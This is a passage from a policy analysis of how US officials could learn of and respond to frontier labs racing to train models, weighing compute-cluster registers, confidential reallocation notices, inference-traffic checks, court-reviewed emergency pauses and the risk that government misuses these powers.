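American officials would probably do better than the table suggests. The method is public, so the White House would call the labs on day 1 and ask what they planned to do. Companies that want licences and government contracts have good reasons to answer. If they refused, the government might be able to demand the information under the Defense Production Act, as Biden's order did, if that power is still in force. The government could have a reasonable picture of the companies' plans by the end of the second week.

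Officials would then have to decide how to respond. The five labs would be doing something legal, and nobody could yet show that the method was dangerous. Officials could ask for a joint pause, or send each lab a letter like the Fable 5 order. If they stopped only one lab, the others would gain the lead. Foreign holders of compute, such as ByteDance, could continue with whatever chips they had even if all five labs stopped.

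If a lab kept its method secret, no one outside would know that a breakthrough had happened. The first sign might be a report from a worried employee. California's law protects certain staff who report a catastrophic danger, but employees who see no danger in the training run have no reason to report it. A regulator might well not learn of the sprint until it saw the finished model.

### What would give regulators more time

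A standing register of large clusters would be the cheapest reform. If it used the 100,000-H100 threshold in Biden's order, it could contain at most about 400 sites, because about 41 million H100 equivalents may be running at the end of 2026. Owners would list the chips installed, the companies that control them and the notice period on each lease. They already know all this, so the paperwork would cost little compared with the clusters.

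Secrecy is a stronger objection to a register than cost. A complete register would help spies, and Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres show that someone might use it as a target list. But satellite images already reveal much of the information about locations. The tenants and lease terms are more sensitive, and a regulator could keep those confidential.

A register would still not show when a developer moves compute to a different workload. The developer would have to report that. For example, the law could require a report within 48 hours whenever a developer puts more than 100,000 H100e on one new project. In the drill, officials would hear from all five labs by day 12, when each run had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 7% of its total. They would then have four weeks to ask questions instead of two days.

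Labs would object that they move chips all the time, and a badly drafted rule would send the regulator too many routine notices. Labs could also easily game the definition of a "new project" by splitting one project into five or describing a new method as an improvement to an old one. A rule based on the number of chips and duration would be harder to evade than one based on what counts as a new method, but it would produce more false alarms.

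Notices could also make a race worse if they leaked. A public notice that Google had just moved 300,000 chips to something new would give every rival a reason to hurry. The regulator would have to keep notices confidential, perhaps for several months, and punish leaks.

Requiring the cloud companies to report as well would let the regulator check what their tenants said, but it would not help with Google, Meta or SpaceX. For them, the nearest substitute is an outside evaluator working inside the company, an arrangement the White House's accord already favours. An evaluator could learn of a sprint on the day it started, but might come to share the company's views after years of working there.

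Technical checks might one day reduce the need to trust labs. Serving text to users requires very little traffic between racks of chips, while ordinary training requires a great deal, so inspectors could limit the traffic on machines that a lab says are for inference. They could also rerun a sample of a machine's outputs to see whether the declared model produced them. Reinforcement learning weakens the first check because most of its work is inference. The second may require the lab to share its model with the inspector. Nobody has shown that either check works across a frontier lab's whole fleet.

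A regulator that has noticed a sprint also needs a lawful way to pause it. Congress could authorise a short emergency stop, say of seven days, that lapses unless a court extends it. Each lab in the drill would lose almost a quarter of its run to a seven-day stop. California's maximum fine, by contrast, is $1 million per violation. That would rent a million H100e for 13 minutes at the $4.50 per H100e-hour that Google pays SpaceX, so it would hardly deter a lab that expected to win a race.

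The strongest objection to all these powers is that the government could misuse them. Officials who learn first about a breakthrough might take it for the military, or use a pause to favour a friendly company. The Fable 5 letter gave Anthropic no detailed reasons, and the Defense Department had already threatened the same company over military use of its models. An independent agency and quick access to a judge would reduce the danger, though they would also slow the response. A government could reasonably start with the register and the confidential notices, which give officials information without letting them stop anything, and attach the court review to any power to pause from the day that power exists.
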